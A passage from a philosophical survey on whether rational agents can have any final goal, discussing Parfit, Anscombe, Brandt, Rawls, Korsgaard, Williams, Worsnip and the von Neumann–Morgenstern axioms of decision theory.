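This is a good reply to the comparison with the monk, since Indy seemed reasonable largely because he wasn't suffering. But Chappell hasn't found any inconsistency in the man who chooses Tuesday. The man can know exactly how bad the experience will be, and all his plans can fit with his choice, so Street could say that he is just another coherent eccentric. Anyone who still finds him irrational is relying on Parfit's original intuition, though Chappell has at least shown that the intuition survives a more careful description of the case.

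Street applies the same approach to an ideally coherent Caligula, who resembles the Roman emperor but whose cruel aims all fit together. According to a reader's comment on exapologist's *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home* (2013), she suggests separating moral reasons from a person's reasons overall. The reader worries that Caligula would not be a good man whatever anyone's attitudes were. Street's suggestion seems compatible with this, since Caligula could be wicked without being irrational.

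### Do the man's later desires count against him?

A Humean might be able to criticise Parfit's man without any outside standard, because on Tuesday the man himself will want the pain to stop. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, discusses a proposal of this kind by David Sobel. Shemmer and Sobel are both subjectivists, who think a person's reasons come from her own desires and concerns. Parfit argued that subjectivists can't explain why everyone has a reason now to prevent her own future agony, since someone might not care about it now.

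Sobel answers with a *transfer principle*: if a person will later have a reason to get something, she has a reason now to help herself get it. On Tuesday the man will have a reason to be free of agony, because he will want it to stop. So he already has a reason on Monday not to book the operation. Sobel compares this to the principle that one should take the means to one's ends. In his view, both principles make a person more effective in serving the concerns she has or will have, without giving her new ones.

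The proposal applies differently to the three versions of the case. Sobel holds that agony, by definition, is a state that the person in it wants to avoid. Indy stays calm on Tuesdays and has no such desire, so he has no later reason to transfer. The man in Chappell's version will hate the experience while it lasts, so the principle gives him a reason not to choose Tuesday.

Shemmer thinks that Sobel's defence of the principle is circular. Sobel says that people who follow it serve their own concerns, but the dispute is about whether a person's future concerns are among those that she ought to serve now. Sobel also argues that the person will be the same person later. Shemmer replies that by this argument her past desires should count as well. He imagines that two years ago he wanted to dig a ditch to protect his house from floods, but never dug it, and that a hurricane has since destroyed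 the house. He clearly has no reason to dig the ditch now. Similarly, a scholar who expects to lose all her intellectual interests and live for money doesn't seem obliged to start helping her future self get rich.

In Shemmer's own view, future reasons only sometimes count now. People often misjudge what they care about, so it can make sense to have a settled policy of treating certain future reasons as if they already applied. For example, a young hiker who leaps from rock to rock along a cliff may say he doesn't care whether he spends his life in a wheelchair, and he may be wrong. But it is hard to see how such a policy could help with Parfit's man, since we are supposed to imagine that he really doesn't care.

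### The saucer of mud

Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), considers someone who says she wants a saucer of mud, but not for any purpose. Anscombe doubts that we can understand her. *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes Anscombe's view that a person must see what she wants "under the aspect of some good". The person may be wrong that the thing has the good feature, but the feature must really be a form of good. If someone wants the mud because she believes it will cure her eczema, we can understand her even if mud does nothing for eczema, because health is a real good.

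Norman, in *Reasons for Actions* (1971), uses the example to argue that some wants are irrational. He says it is unintelligible to want just a saucer of mud, but intelligible to want one in order to enjoy, say, its smell or the feeling of owning something. He concludes that a person can't always give "I just want it" as her final reason for acting. When she does have a reason, it comes from what the thing is like, not from her wanting it.

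Hubin, who calls the woman Scarlet, thinks people can find her desire unintelligible in several ways, none of which shows that she has no reason to get the mud. For example, they may not know exactly what she wants. She may want to own a saucer of mud because she thinks owning one is an honour, or she may want to hold one, no matter who owns it, because she thinks that holding it protects her from poltergeists. But she could clear this up without giving any further reason, by saying that she wants to have this particular saucer with her at all times.

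Hubin also thinks we can understand Scarlet's desire without knowing how she came to have it, just as we can understand a belief without knowing what caused it. Even if we knew the cause, we might lack what he calls sympathetic understanding, which means seeing what role the mud plays in her life. If she said the mud came from her old home and reminded her of her land, we would sympathise at once. Without such an explanation we don't understand *her*, but in Hubin's view she still has a reason to hold the mud if that is what she wants. He thinks Norman has confused understanding why someone has a desire with understanding why it is rational for her to act on it.

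Norman might mean only that Scarlet can give no further reason for her desire. Hubin agrees that she can't, but says the same is true of all basic desires, including the desire to avoid pain. We find the desire to avoid pain easier to explain because nearly everyone shares the physiology and psychology behind it. In his view, this gives it no better rational foundation than the desire for mud.

Hubin's answer is a little quick, because Norman doesn't ask for an endless series of reasons. Norman thinks some descriptions of a thing make further reasons unnecessary, and "it would hurt" is a plausible example. On his view, someone who says she avoids a hot stove because it would hurt has given a complete reason, but someone who says she wants the mud because it is mud has not. Hubin thinks the first answer satisfies us only because we are all built to avoid pain. Norman and Hubin agree about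 which desires people find intelligible, but disagree about whether their intelligibility is evidence of what is worth wanting or only of what human beings are like.

### The man who turns on radios

Warren Quinn's example in *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993) more directly challenges the claim that every basic desire gives a reason. Quinn imagines being in an odd state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees that is off. He has no further purpose, such as hearing music or the news or avoiding silence. Quinn can't see how this state gives him any reason to turn on a radio, even a weak one.

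The example is a problem for the theory that a desire is just a disposition to act, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the most widely held theory of desire. On the simplest version, wanting tea is just being disposed to get some, and any pleasure in the thought of tea is a side effect. By this standard the man wants radios to be on, and if every basic desire gives a reason, he has a reason to turn them on.

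A Humean can answer that a desire requires more than a disposition. Perhaps the person must also be pleased by the thought of getting the thing, or find that her mind keeps returning to it. Hubin mentions in a note that fleeting desires may not give reasons if nothing in the person's values supports them, and that "intrinsic valuing" might be a better term for what he has in mind. The man with the radios doesn't seem to value anything about them.

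This answer deals with Quinn's example, but it changes the Humean claim. Reasons now come from a richer kind of desire, and the Humean has to define that kind without requiring the person to see something good in what she wants, since that requirement would come close to agreeing with Anscombe. Quinn's example also doesn't show that there is anything wrong with the aim of having radios on. Suppose the man came to love the sight of a glowing dial, was delighted whenever he found a silent radio and felt his day was wasted if he didn't. He would then be very like Scarlet, and Hubin would say he had a reason.

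### Would the goal survive the facts?

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt proposes that a desire is irrational if it would not survive *cognitive psychotherapy*, in which the person repeatedly pictures all the relevant available information, as vividly as possible and at suitable times. The test doesn't depend on whether anyone else approves of the desire or understands it. For example, if someone would stop wanting children after vividly imagining the dirty nappies, sleepless nights and endless squabbles, her desire for children is irrational by this test, although Hubin remarks that there are also considerations on the other side.

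Brandt distinguishes two ways an action can be rational. It is rational "to a first approximation" if the person would do it with her present desires and the best possible beliefs. It is *fully* rational if she would do it with the best possible beliefs and only rational desires. An action that serves a desire that would not survive cognitive psychotherapy can be rational in the first way but not the second.

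Hubin objects that a desire can disappear for reasons unrelated to whether it is sensible. He imagines wanting tripe, the lining of a cow's stomach, for dinner. If he dwelt on where it came from, he might lose his appetite. That would show that he was squeamish, but not that he has no reason to order tripe tonight, while he still wants it. Similarly, someone might want to spend her life with a partner, but would stop wanting this if she knew every thought the partner had ever had. She will never know them all, so it is hard to see why this should count against the relationship.

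Hubin says the test is whether a desire *should* disappear when the person learns the facts, not whether it *would*. An investor should stop wanting shares that she learns are about to crash, because they are no longer a means to making money. But the facts about the tripe's origin don't show that it would fail to give him what he wants. Thinking vividly about the facts could in principle cause a chemical change in the brain that removed a person's ability to want anything, and this would show nothing about whether her original desires were rational.

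Brandt tries to exclude irrelevant information. He counts a fact as relevant to a desire only if it affects the desire because of what the fact is about, and only if it wouldn't affect every other desire in the same way. Hubin thinks this still lets in too much. Thinking vividly about Nazi atrocities might put someone off her dinner but strengthen her desire to oppose fascism. Brandt's rule would then make the atrocities relevant to whether she should eat. Hubin also suggests that the outcome could depend on something as arbitrary as the order in which a person thinks about the facts.

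Brandt argues that people should care about his test because they generally dislike having desires they know to be irrational, and because such desires tend to harm them. But he admits that this argument doesn't work on someone who cares about neither happiness nor inner harmony. Hubin therefore sees no conflict with his own view, because most people would have a reason to want desires that pass the test, but it would come from other desires they already have.

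The distinction between *would* and *should* is a good objection to Brandt, but it doesn't show that basic desires are beyond criticism. In Hubin's example, the investor's desire should disappear because it was only a means. Someone like Parfit could accept the distinction and add that the desire for agony on a Tuesday should disappear too, because agony is bad whenever it happens. Hubin would again ask what standard this depends on. Brandt had hoped to avoid that question with a psychological test, but if Hubin is right, no such test can settle it.

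### The grass counter and the recluse

Another difficulty is that very odd goals could pass Brandt's kind of test. Rawls uses a similar idea to define what is good for a person. Following Henry Sidgwick, he says the best plan for someone is the one he would choose after careful reflection if he knew all the relevant facts. Rawls applies this to the man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. If that is his nature and there is no practical way to change him, a rational plan for him will centre on counting grass, and Rawls accepts that this makes counting grass good for him.

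Rawls says that we would be surprised to meet such a man. One explanation is what he calls the Aristotelian Principle, the tendency of people to enjoy using their abilities, and to enjoy it more as the activity becomes more complex. Someone who solves difficult mathematical problems for a living would normally find counting grass very dull. But Rawls regards the principle as a psychological fact that probably has an evolutionary explanation, which he says doesn't justify it. So someone who lacked the tendency would be unusual, but lacking it wouldn't make him irrational.

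Talia is harder to defend in this way, because she gets no great pleasure from her counting. Rawls's conclusion depends heavily on the man's enjoyment, since most people can see why someone would do what he enjoys. Without much enjoyment, Talia's goal is much closer to wanting a saucer of mud.

Piper (1988), in *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, thinks the grass counter's goal is obviously irrational and that this is a serious problem for Humeans. She criticises the instrumentalist view of reason, which she calls the utility-maximization model of rationality. She adds the example of the billionaire Howard Hughes, who in his last years, as she describes him, aimed to stay in a drugged half-sleep, watch old films continually, lie in a dark and dirty room cut off from all human contact, and acquire vast amounts of land and money. Her other example is someone who wants to spend his evenings howling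 at the moon.

If Hughes pursued these ends efficiently, the model classes his actions as rational. Piper concludes that either the model is flawed or rationality is less important to how we understand ourselves as agents than many philosophers have believed. Many of Hume's interpreters have tried to avoid this conclusion by finding limits on rational ends elsewhere in his work. Piper argues that the texts don't support these limits, and that Hume meant what he said about preferring one's own lesser good.

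A Humean can explain part of our reaction to Hughes. His way of life presumably damaged his health and kept him from getting other things he wanted. Perhaps he also wished that he didn't want to live like that. Harry Frankfurt has argued that it matters whether a person endorses her desires through higher-order desires, which are desires about which desires to have. But Piper objects in a later chapter, *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, that higher-order desires are still desires, so we need a reason to give them more authority than the others. If that reason is a desire of a still higher order, its authority needs a reason too. So Humeans who want to criticise a person's ends by appeal to her other desires must say why those desires have authority, much as Hubin asks Parfit to say why his standard does.

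Piper admits that she is using "irrational" in a further sense she has not yet explained. Her examples therefore show that the utility model leaves out a criticism many people want to make, but not what that criticism is.

### How much weight can the intuitions bear?

When people judge that something is wrong with the man who ignores Tuesdays, they may not all mean the same thing. If a person's beliefs are false, what she has reason to do can differ from what it is rational for her to do, as with the drinker who took petrol for gin. *Rationality and Reasons* (Parfit, 2001) holds that the two are the same when a person knows the relevant facts. Since the man knows exactly what the agony will be like, Parfit can say both that he has no reason to prefer it and that he is irrational. Philosophers who use "rational" only to mean that a person's attitudes are coherent can agree that he has no good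 reason for his preference but deny that he is irrational, so the intuition that something is wrong with him doesn't settle which view is right.

People who think Hughes and Caligula are irrational may partly be responding to Hughes's illness and apparent misery, or to Caligula's cruelty. The saucer of mud example involves no illness or cruelty, and people react to it with something much closer to puzzlement than to criticism. The desire for agony on a Tuesday is probably the best example for Parfit's side, because the man harms nobody else and nearly everyone thinks that agony is bad for the person who suffers it.

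Humeans can't ignore such a widespread judgment, since they rely on intuition themselves when they condemn Howard's refusal of his injections. If a theory implies that someone who knowingly chooses agony over mild pain has made no mistake, that counts against the theory, though its advantages might outweigh this. But a Humean who accepts this implication has not contradicted himself. To refute him, his critics would need an argument that reason itself requires everyone to care about their future pain.

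These intuitions are also poor evidence about which goals agents have. Our surprise at the grass counter reflects some real knowledge, since none of the many people we have met lived for counting grass, but it would be a poor guide to a mind with a different origin.

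## Does reason give every rational agent some of its goals?

Immanuel Kant and his followers argue that every rational agent must have certain goals, whatever else she happens to want. They start from what it is to be a rational agent, whereas Parfit and Norman started from a strange goal and tried to say what was wrong with it. If the Kantians are right, Talia may be free to count her grass, but she would be irrational if she didn't also care about other people.

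In his *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant distinguishes two kinds of command. A *hypothetical imperative* is a command to do something as a means to an end one has. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone who intends to go to law school is told to take the admissions test. If she gives up on law school, the command no longer applies to her. A *categorical imperative*, such as the command to help someone who is drowning nearby, applies to people whatever their ends are.

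Hypothetical imperatives don't give anyone a goal. In Kant's examples, a doctor who wants to cure someone and a poisoner who wants to kill someone must both take the means to succeed. If the rule simply required the poisoner to use poison, it would require something that morality forbids. Many philosophers therefore think people can follow the rule either by taking the means or by giving up the end. On this view, the poisoner complies equally well by buying the poison or by deciding not to kill anyone, and only a categorical imperative could determine which he should do.

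A command can apply to everyone without giving everyone a reason to obey it. As Worsnip recounts in *Immorality and Irrationality*, Philippa Foot made this point in 1972 with the etiquette rule that people should answer third-person invitations in the third person. The rule applies even to people who don't care about etiquette, but they may have no reason to follow it. Kantians therefore have to show that morality, unlike etiquette, gives people a reason to obey it even if they don't care about it.

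### Does being an agent commit anyone to anything?

Kant thought hypothetical imperatives needed little explanation, because anyone who wills an end also wills the necessary means, to the extent that reason governs his actions. By "willing", Kant means something closer to intending than wanting. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard (1997) asks why people should follow even these imperatives, and gives two answers.

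Korsgaard's first answer is that willing an end *is* committing oneself to bringing it about, and therefore to taking the means. Someone who intends to become a doctor but won't sit the entrance exam has broken a commitment she made to herself. On Korsgaard's view, nobody can will an end without making such a commitment, but people can fail to keep it.

Korsgaard thinks that a person who wills an end must regard it as good in some way and believe there is a reason to pursue it. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, calls this a normative interpretation of choice. But people sometimes pursue ends they see nothing good in. A man may set out to send his former wife an abusive letter while thinking there is no reason to send it. If he knows he needs a stamp and makes no effort to get one, he is incoherent in the same way as anyone who neglects a necessary means to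 an end, even though he never endorsed his own. Korsgaard's first answer doesn't explain his incoherence.

Korsgaard's second answer concerns someone who *never* takes the means to their ends, because timidity, idleness or depression always gets in the way. One desire after another controls this person. Korsgaard argues that such a person never really wills anything, and so doesn't exist as an agent. She concludes that being an agent requires following the rule.

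Niko Kolodny and others object that this argument can't explain what is wrong with a single lapse. Howard, who refuses the injections he needs to live past fifty, may keep his appointments, pay his bills and finish what he starts. He will still be an agent after he leaves the clinic, so the threat of ceasing to be one gives him no reason to have the injections. At most, the argument gives people a reason not to lapse too often.

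David Enoch raises a more general objection in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Suppose nobody counts as an agent without certain aims or commitments. Someone could reply that she is happy to be a "shmagent", someone very like an agent but without them. Enoch compares her to a person who moves chess pieces around with no interest in checkmate. Perhaps that person isn't really playing chess, but this gives them no reason to try for checkmate unless they have a reason to play chess. Likewise, facts about what agents must aim at give the shmagent no reason to adopt those aims unless she has a reason to be an agent.

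Defenders of Korsgaard's approach, including Luca Ferrero, reply that people can stop playing chess but can't step outside agency. Anyone who asks whether she has a reason to be an agent is already acting as one by looking for reasons and weighing them. Enoch objects that being unable to stop doing something doesn't give one a reason to do it well. Ferrero's reply is fairly convincing for very thin commitments, since it would be odd to ask for a reason without being disposed to respond to one. It is much harder to see how asking the question could commit someone to caring about strangers, and Kantians need a commitment of that kind if reason is to give every agent a moral goal.

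### The parity argument

Korsgaard and Jean Hampton also try to show that Humeans rely on the kind of requirement they reject. Finlay, who opposes the argument, sets it out roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who has an end ought to take the means to it or give it up.
2. This is true whatever a person wants, so it doesn't get its authority from any particular desire.
3. So reason makes at least one demand that no desire supplies.
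4. So a Humean can't reject other demands of reason merely because no desire supplies them.

A Humean might answer that everyone has a general desire to take the means to her ends, perhaps because of evolution. But someone could lack this desire, and the rule that she should take the means to her ends would still seem to apply to her.

The conclusion removes only one objection to categorical imperatives. Someone could accept it and still think that the rule about means is the only requirement of reason.

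Korsgaard draws a stronger conclusion, that people can't be required to take the means to their ends unless they are also required to have certain ends. One thought behind this is that the requirement to take the means only passes reasons from ends to means. If a student has no reason to become a doctor, then having that goal gives her no reason to take the entrance exam. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, describes this as the charge that Humeans can explain how reasons are transmitted but not where they come from.

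Hubin thinks the charge rests on a misunderstanding of what the Humean theory is for. A Humean need not say that an end gives us reasons only if we have a reason to pursue it. He can say that people have reason to do whatever would best satisfy their strongest desires for things in themselves. If the student wants to be a doctor for its own sake, her reason starts with that desire. Korsgaard could ask why anyone should believe this view, but it isn't incoherent. And even if every end did need a reason, different people might have reasons for different ends, so it wouldn't follow that there is any end everyone must have.

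Hubin also uses the king in *The Little Prince* to illustrate Korsgaard's complaint about Howard, that Humeans leave no room for irrational action. The king claims that even the sun obeys him, but he looks up the time of sunset before ordering it to set. The rule about means would be as empty as the king's order if people by definition most wanted whatever they chose, but Hubin thinks Humeans don't need to accept that definition.

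Finlay rejects the first step. He thinks a genuine requirement of reason must be possible to break, and that people must reasonably be expected to follow it. The second condition rules out several versions of the rule. If the rule required people to take the necessary means to anything they desired, a man who wanted to give his wife a sapphire ring and could get one only by theft would have to steal it. If it required them to take the means or stop desiring the end, it would be unfair to someone who values world peace but believes that only slaughtering half the world's population could achieve it, because she can sensibly go on valuing peace without acting on it.

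So the rule can only be about what a person wills, not everything she desires. Finlay argues that no version meets both conditions, because nobody can really will an end while refusing what she believes to be the only means. This protects Humeans from the parity argument, but only if they give up the natural thought that people like Howard fail to take the means to ends they still have.

### Dreier and the tortoise

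James Dreier defends the Humean by arguing that the rule about means differs from every other supposed requirement. He uses a dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895, in which a tortoise accepts the following premises:

- Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- The two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing.

The tortoise accepts the first two premises but won't accept the conclusion, that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to accept a further premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise accepts it, but still doesn't draw the conclusion. Achilles could go on adding premises forever, because no extra premise will make the tortoise ready to infer anything from the premises he has.

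The disorganised Talia, who knows that she needs a running tally but won't keep one, has a similar problem. Suppose a friend persuades her to adopt the goal of taking the means to her ends. Keeping a tally is a means to that goal too, but if knowing that something is a means to her goal doesn't move her to do it, she still won't keep one. The rule that we should take the means to our ends therefore can't just be another goal.

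Dreier infers that nobody could give a reason to a person who never moved from ends to means, and concludes that "the only ultimate sort of reasons are instrumental reasons". This would give Humeans a principled ground for accepting the requirement to take the means to one's ends and rejecting other requirements. A person who ignores all connections between means and ends can't act on any reason, whereas ignoring morality still leaves a person able to respond to other kinds of reasons.

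The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two doubts about this. First, even if a person needs a certain disposition to respond to reasons, nothing follows about which reasons there are. Someone must be able to hear to follow spoken instructions, but her hearing doesn't determine what the instructions are. Second, the parallel claim about belief looks false. If all the evidence shows that it is raining, Lewis Carroll's tortoise plausibly has a reason to believe that it is, even though he can't be relied on to draw the conclusion. Likewise, a person who ignored means and ends might have reasons he couldn't act on.

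Dreier has found a real difference between the rule about means and a moral rule, and this weakens the parity argument. But the difference concerns what people need to act on reasons, so a Kantian can accept it and still claim that everyone has a reason to help a drowning stranger.

Korsgaard uses the same regress against *realists*, who think there are facts about what people ought to do that don't depend on anyone's deliberation. If it is a fact that people ought to take the means to their ends, a sceptic can ask why she should apply this fact to her own actions. If the realist adds a second fact, that she ought to apply the first, she can ask the same question about the second. A realist can reply that the sceptic hasn't understood what it means to say that she ought to do something.

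Korsgaard holds that the principles of practical reason bind people because these principles are part of being a rational agent. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, call this view Kantian constructivism. It treats both hypothetical and categorical imperatives as laws that agents give themselves. *The normative source of Kantian hypothetical imperatives* disputes this as a reading of Kant, on the grounds that this reading confuses the norms of instrumental reasoning with those of morality.

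### Would fully rational agents want the same things?

Bernard Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation, starting from motives she already has, could motivate her to do it. He called such reasons *internal* and denied that there are *external* reasons, which would apply to a person whatever her motives were. We can truthfully tell a selfish man that he is selfish, but if nothing he cares about gives him a reason to change, Williams considered it "bluff" to call him irrational.

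On Worsnip's reconstruction, Williams's main argument starts from the claim that a reason must be capable of explaining why someone acts on it. An external reason doesn't depend on anything the person cares about, so it could explain her action only if she came to believe in it. Someone who believes in external reasons must therefore say that a person who deliberated rationally would come to be moved by them, whatever she wanted at the start. If she would be moved because of motives she already has, the reason is internal after all. Otherwise, deliberation must be able to produce a motive without drawing on existing ones, which Williams, like Hume, thinks is impossible.

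The argument allows for one kind of universal reason. If sound deliberation would lead everyone to the same motive, whatever motives they started with, then everyone would have an *internal* reason to act on it.

Michael Smith makes a claim of this kind in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He says that what a person has reason to do is what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and deliberates correctly, which includes making her desires more coherent and unified. For instance, someone who wants to help her neighbour, her cousin and a man she met on a train might come to want to help people in need generally, because this desire would make sense of the other three. Smith thinks that when people argue about what there is reason to do, they assume that fully rational people would converge on the same desires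 about what to do in any situation. He doesn't claim to have proved that they would, but he is hopeful, partly because moral argument has already produced a good deal of agreement.

Street's coherent Caligula is a problem for Smith. If Caligula enjoys the suffering of slaves, soldiers and senators, the general desire that best unifies these tastes may be a desire for everyone to suffer. Making his desires more coherent would then make him worse. Smith can say that Caligula still isn't fully rational, but would need some standard besides coherence to show it. Moral agreement among people is also weak evidence about rational agents in general, since people have similar needs and emotions and live in societies that have long influenced each other.

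Julia Markovits offers a more direct argument in *Moral Reason* (2014). She thinks it is incoherent to value a means without valuing the more fundamental end it serves. According to Worsnip, she argues that someone who values regular flossing must therefore value healthy teeth. If she values healthy teeth, she must in turn value avoiding pain or living longer, and therefore value herself. If she values herself, she must value humanity, which means respecting other people and not treating them merely as tools. Markovits thinks a similar chain leads from any end to humanity. Since every agent has some end, on her view every agent who doesn't value humanity is incoherent.

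Worsnip objects that the first link already fails. It is incoherent to value flossing *as a means to healthy teeth* while not valuing healthy teeth, but someone could value flossing for its own sake, much as Talia values her count. This seems odd because healthy teeth are the only good reason most of us can see for flossing, but that is a judgment about reasons, not coherence. Worsnip proposes that one should be able to recognise an incoherent set of attitudes without deciding what is a good reason for what. People who disagree about taxation, for example, can all see that it is incoherent to believe both that every tax is illegitimate and that sales taxes are legitimate. But they would have to agree on the point of flossing before they could see anything wrong with the flosser.

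A combination of attitudes can be coherent even if nobody should have it. In Worsnip's example, a man has good reason to propose to his partner tonight, and equally good reason to watch a gory horror film with her. Doing both would be a terrible idea. If he intends to do both because he thinks they will go well together, he is badly mistaken, but his intentions are still coherent.

Markovits could use "incoherent" more broadly, but Worsnip thinks this would defeat her purpose. Markovits hopes to settle disputes about reasons by appealing to a standard of coherence that both sides already accept. She can't do that if the standard depends on the disputed reasons. The objection is powerful, and Worsnip thinks it also applies to Korsgaard's version of the project. Anyone who argues from an arbitrary end to one particular end has to claim at some point that the particular end is what makes the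 arbitrary one worth having, and a coherent agent can reject that claim.

In *Practical Reason Not as Such*, Walden (2018) looks for a position between Korsgaard, who thinks practical reasoning as such commits everyone to moral principles, and Street, who thinks it commits people to almost nothing beyond what they already value. He points out that some influences on action are neither desires nor part of reasoning in general. For example, a museum visitor usually joins the back of a queue because he has absorbed a social norm that keeps him from even thinking of pushing in. Walden compares such norms to the grammar of a particular language, which speakers don't choose as they choose what to say, but which isn't shared by all languages.

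He argues that features like these can help determine which judgments about reasons are correct for an agent. If so, some reasons come neither from an agent's desires nor from reason as such. But these would not be reasons for *every* rational agent, since an agent from a society without queues might never have absorbed the norm.

### Is immorality irrational?

Worsnip thinks the answer depends on the kind of irrationality, because immorality is substantively irrational but not structurally irrational. An immoral person fails to respond to reasons she has, but her attitudes may fit together perfectly. He limits the claim to *gross* immorality, in which the moral reasons against an action outweigh everything in its favour. He also makes an exception for people who, through no fault of their own, don't know what morality requires.

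Foot argued that a man who rejects morality because he sees no reason to follow it "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". Worsnip agrees that the man may be consistent, but says this shows only that he is *structurally* rational. To conclude that he has no reason to be moral, Foot would have to show that he is responding to all the reasons he has, and she gives no argument for that.

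Worsnip makes a similar criticism of Williams's claim that external reasons would have to move anyone who deliberated rationally. If deliberating rationally just means removing incoherence, defenders of external reasons can deny the claim, since they never said that selfish people were incoherent. If it includes responding to reasons, they can accept the claim but deny that deliberation has to start from an existing motive. Williams might insist that nobody can be moved without one, but Worsnip thinks defenders of external reasons can reject that, which leaves at best a standoff.

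Worsnip's best case for distinguishing the two kinds of irrationality may be Ben, who wants above all to avoid doing wrong. Ben knows that eating meat contributes to animal suffering, but he believes, without good grounds, that this suffering doesn't matter much morally. If eating meat is wrong, even Williams could say that Ben has a reason to stop, since stopping would serve his desire to avoid doing wrong. Yet in one sense Ben isn't being irrational when he orders a steak. Worsnip explains this by saying that Ben's attitudes are coherent, and the same explanation works for someone who doesn't care about morality at all. A lack of external reasons can't explain Ben's case, because he has an internal reason to stop.

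Worsnip argues that immorality is nonetheless irrational in the substantive sense by comparing it to belief in a flat earth. A conspiracy theorist can have a perfectly coherent story in which all the scientists are lying, but most people would still call him irrational because he has excellent evidence that the earth is round and doesn't respond to it. If ignoring good reasons for a belief is irrational, Worsnip sees no ground for treating moral reasons differently.

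Benjamin Kiesewetter has a narrower account, on which an attitude is irrational only if a person's reasons could not support it in any possible situation. He counts indifference to future Tuesdays as irrational on this test, but not most immoral intentions. Worsnip objects that the flat-earther would not count as irrational either, since there could have been good evidence for a flat earth. Nor would someone who intended to start a nuclear war, because in some conceivable situation the war would do more good than harm.

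Worsnip's distinction settles part of the dispute. If he is right, a structurally rational agent can have a monstrous goal, and reasoning from her own attitudes may never reveal a mistake. Many Humeans would agree, but they would deny that she is ignoring a reason. On that point, Worsnip mainly claims that his view should be the default. He says that anyone who believes in moral requirements but denies that they give everyone reasons must explain what is missing. Hubin claims a similar advantage for the Humean side, so neither side can win just by saying that the other has the burden of proof.

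Humeans do have an explanation, since Foot's example shows that a rule can apply to people without giving them a reason to follow it. Worsnip can ask why morality should be like etiquette here and not like evidence, which gives the flat-earther a reason whether he cares about it or not. The natural Humean answer is that a belief is mistaken if it doesn't match the world, whereas a goal has nothing to match. Kantians and realists must then explain how a coherent agent's goal could be mistaken. Realists appeal to independent facts about what is worth pursuing, which Humeans don't accept. Kantians hoped to do without such facts by relying on commitments that every agent already has, but the commitments that seem hardest to escape are too minimal to give anyone a particular goal.

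## What does decision theory require of an agent's preferences?

Many Humeans think a person's preferences can be irrational because they don't fit together, even if no single preference can be irrational on its own. Decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, has the most exact account of how preferences should fit together. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out a short list of conditions on preferences, called axioms. Anyone whose preferences meet these axioms chooses as if she were maximising expected utility.

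The axioms concern preferences between *prospects*. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 50% chance of tea and a 50% chance of coffee. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) defines an outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. If Nora cares whether her tea is hot, "tea" is too vague to be an outcome, and "hot tea" and "cold tea" are different outcomes.

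### The four axioms

In plain words, the axioms are:

- *Completeness*: given any two prospects, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then she likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: if she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a gamble between X and some third prospect Z to a gamble between Y and Z, as long as Z has the same probability in both gambles and that probability is less than 1.
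- *Continuity*: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then she prefers some gamble between X and Z to having Y for certain, and she prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z.

Independence is the easiest to break without noticing. In one of Gustafsson's examples, someone prefers a certain $1 million to a half chance of $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. She also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since she might get nothing either way. But a one-in-three chance of $3 million is just a two-in-three chance of playing the gamble she turned down. Write u for her utility function and let u($0) be 0. Her two preferences then require:

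u($1m) > ½ × u($3m)

⅓ × u($3m) > ⅔ × u($1m)

Multiplying the second line by 1.5 gives ½ × u($3m) > u($1m), which contradicts the first. No utility function fits both preferences.

Someone violates continuity if she prefers two chocolate bars to one, and one bar to sudden death, but wouldn't accept any chance of death, however tiny, to get the second bar.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem says that if an agent meets all four axioms, some function u assigns a number to each outcome so that she likes prospect X at least as much as prospect Y exactly when X has at least as high an expected utility. The expected utility of X is:

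EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o)

Here p(o) is the probability of outcome o in X, and the sum runs over all the outcomes that X could lead to.

One can work out an agent's utilities from its choices between gambles. Suppose Nora likes tea best, then coffee, then water, and we assign tea a utility of 1 and water 0. If she is indifferent between coffee for certain and a gamble with a 0.7 chance of tea and a 0.3 chance of water, coffee must have a utility of 0.7.

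The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by 10 and adding 20 gives 30 for tea, 27 for coffee and 20 for water, and the gamble still has the same value as coffee, since 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 20 = 27. The agent's preferences therefore determine the function except for its scale and zero point, which are also what differ between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The numbers only summarise what the agent prefers and how she trades off risks, so a utility of 0 or 1,000 doesn't show whether an outcome is worth having.

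### What the axioms leave open

The axioms don't refer to tea, pain, other people or any other particular thing. If someone's preferences satisfy the axioms, they still will after we swap tea and water throughout. The person who would rather see the world destroyed than scratch a finger can satisfy them too. If we assign a utility of 1 to the destruction of the world and 0 to the scratch, and rank every gamble between them by its expected utility, the resulting preferences are coherent.

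Decision theory appeals to Humeans largely because, as Wallace and Kiesewetter explain, its requirements arise from the whole set of an agent's preferences, without any independent standard for judging her individual ends. Some theorists would first correct the preferences, for instance by ignoring a desire that depends on a false belief. Wallace and Kiesewetter think a Humean can't also exclude desires that survive this correction but are objectionable in themselves, because that would abandon the Humean framework.

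The axioms do restrict the *form* of a person's concerns. Suppose Talia cared about things besides her count of the grass, but wouldn't accept even the smallest risk to the count for any amount of them. She would violate the continuity axiom, like the person with the chocolate bars. She could satisfy the axiom and still count grass by giving the count an enormous but finite weight.

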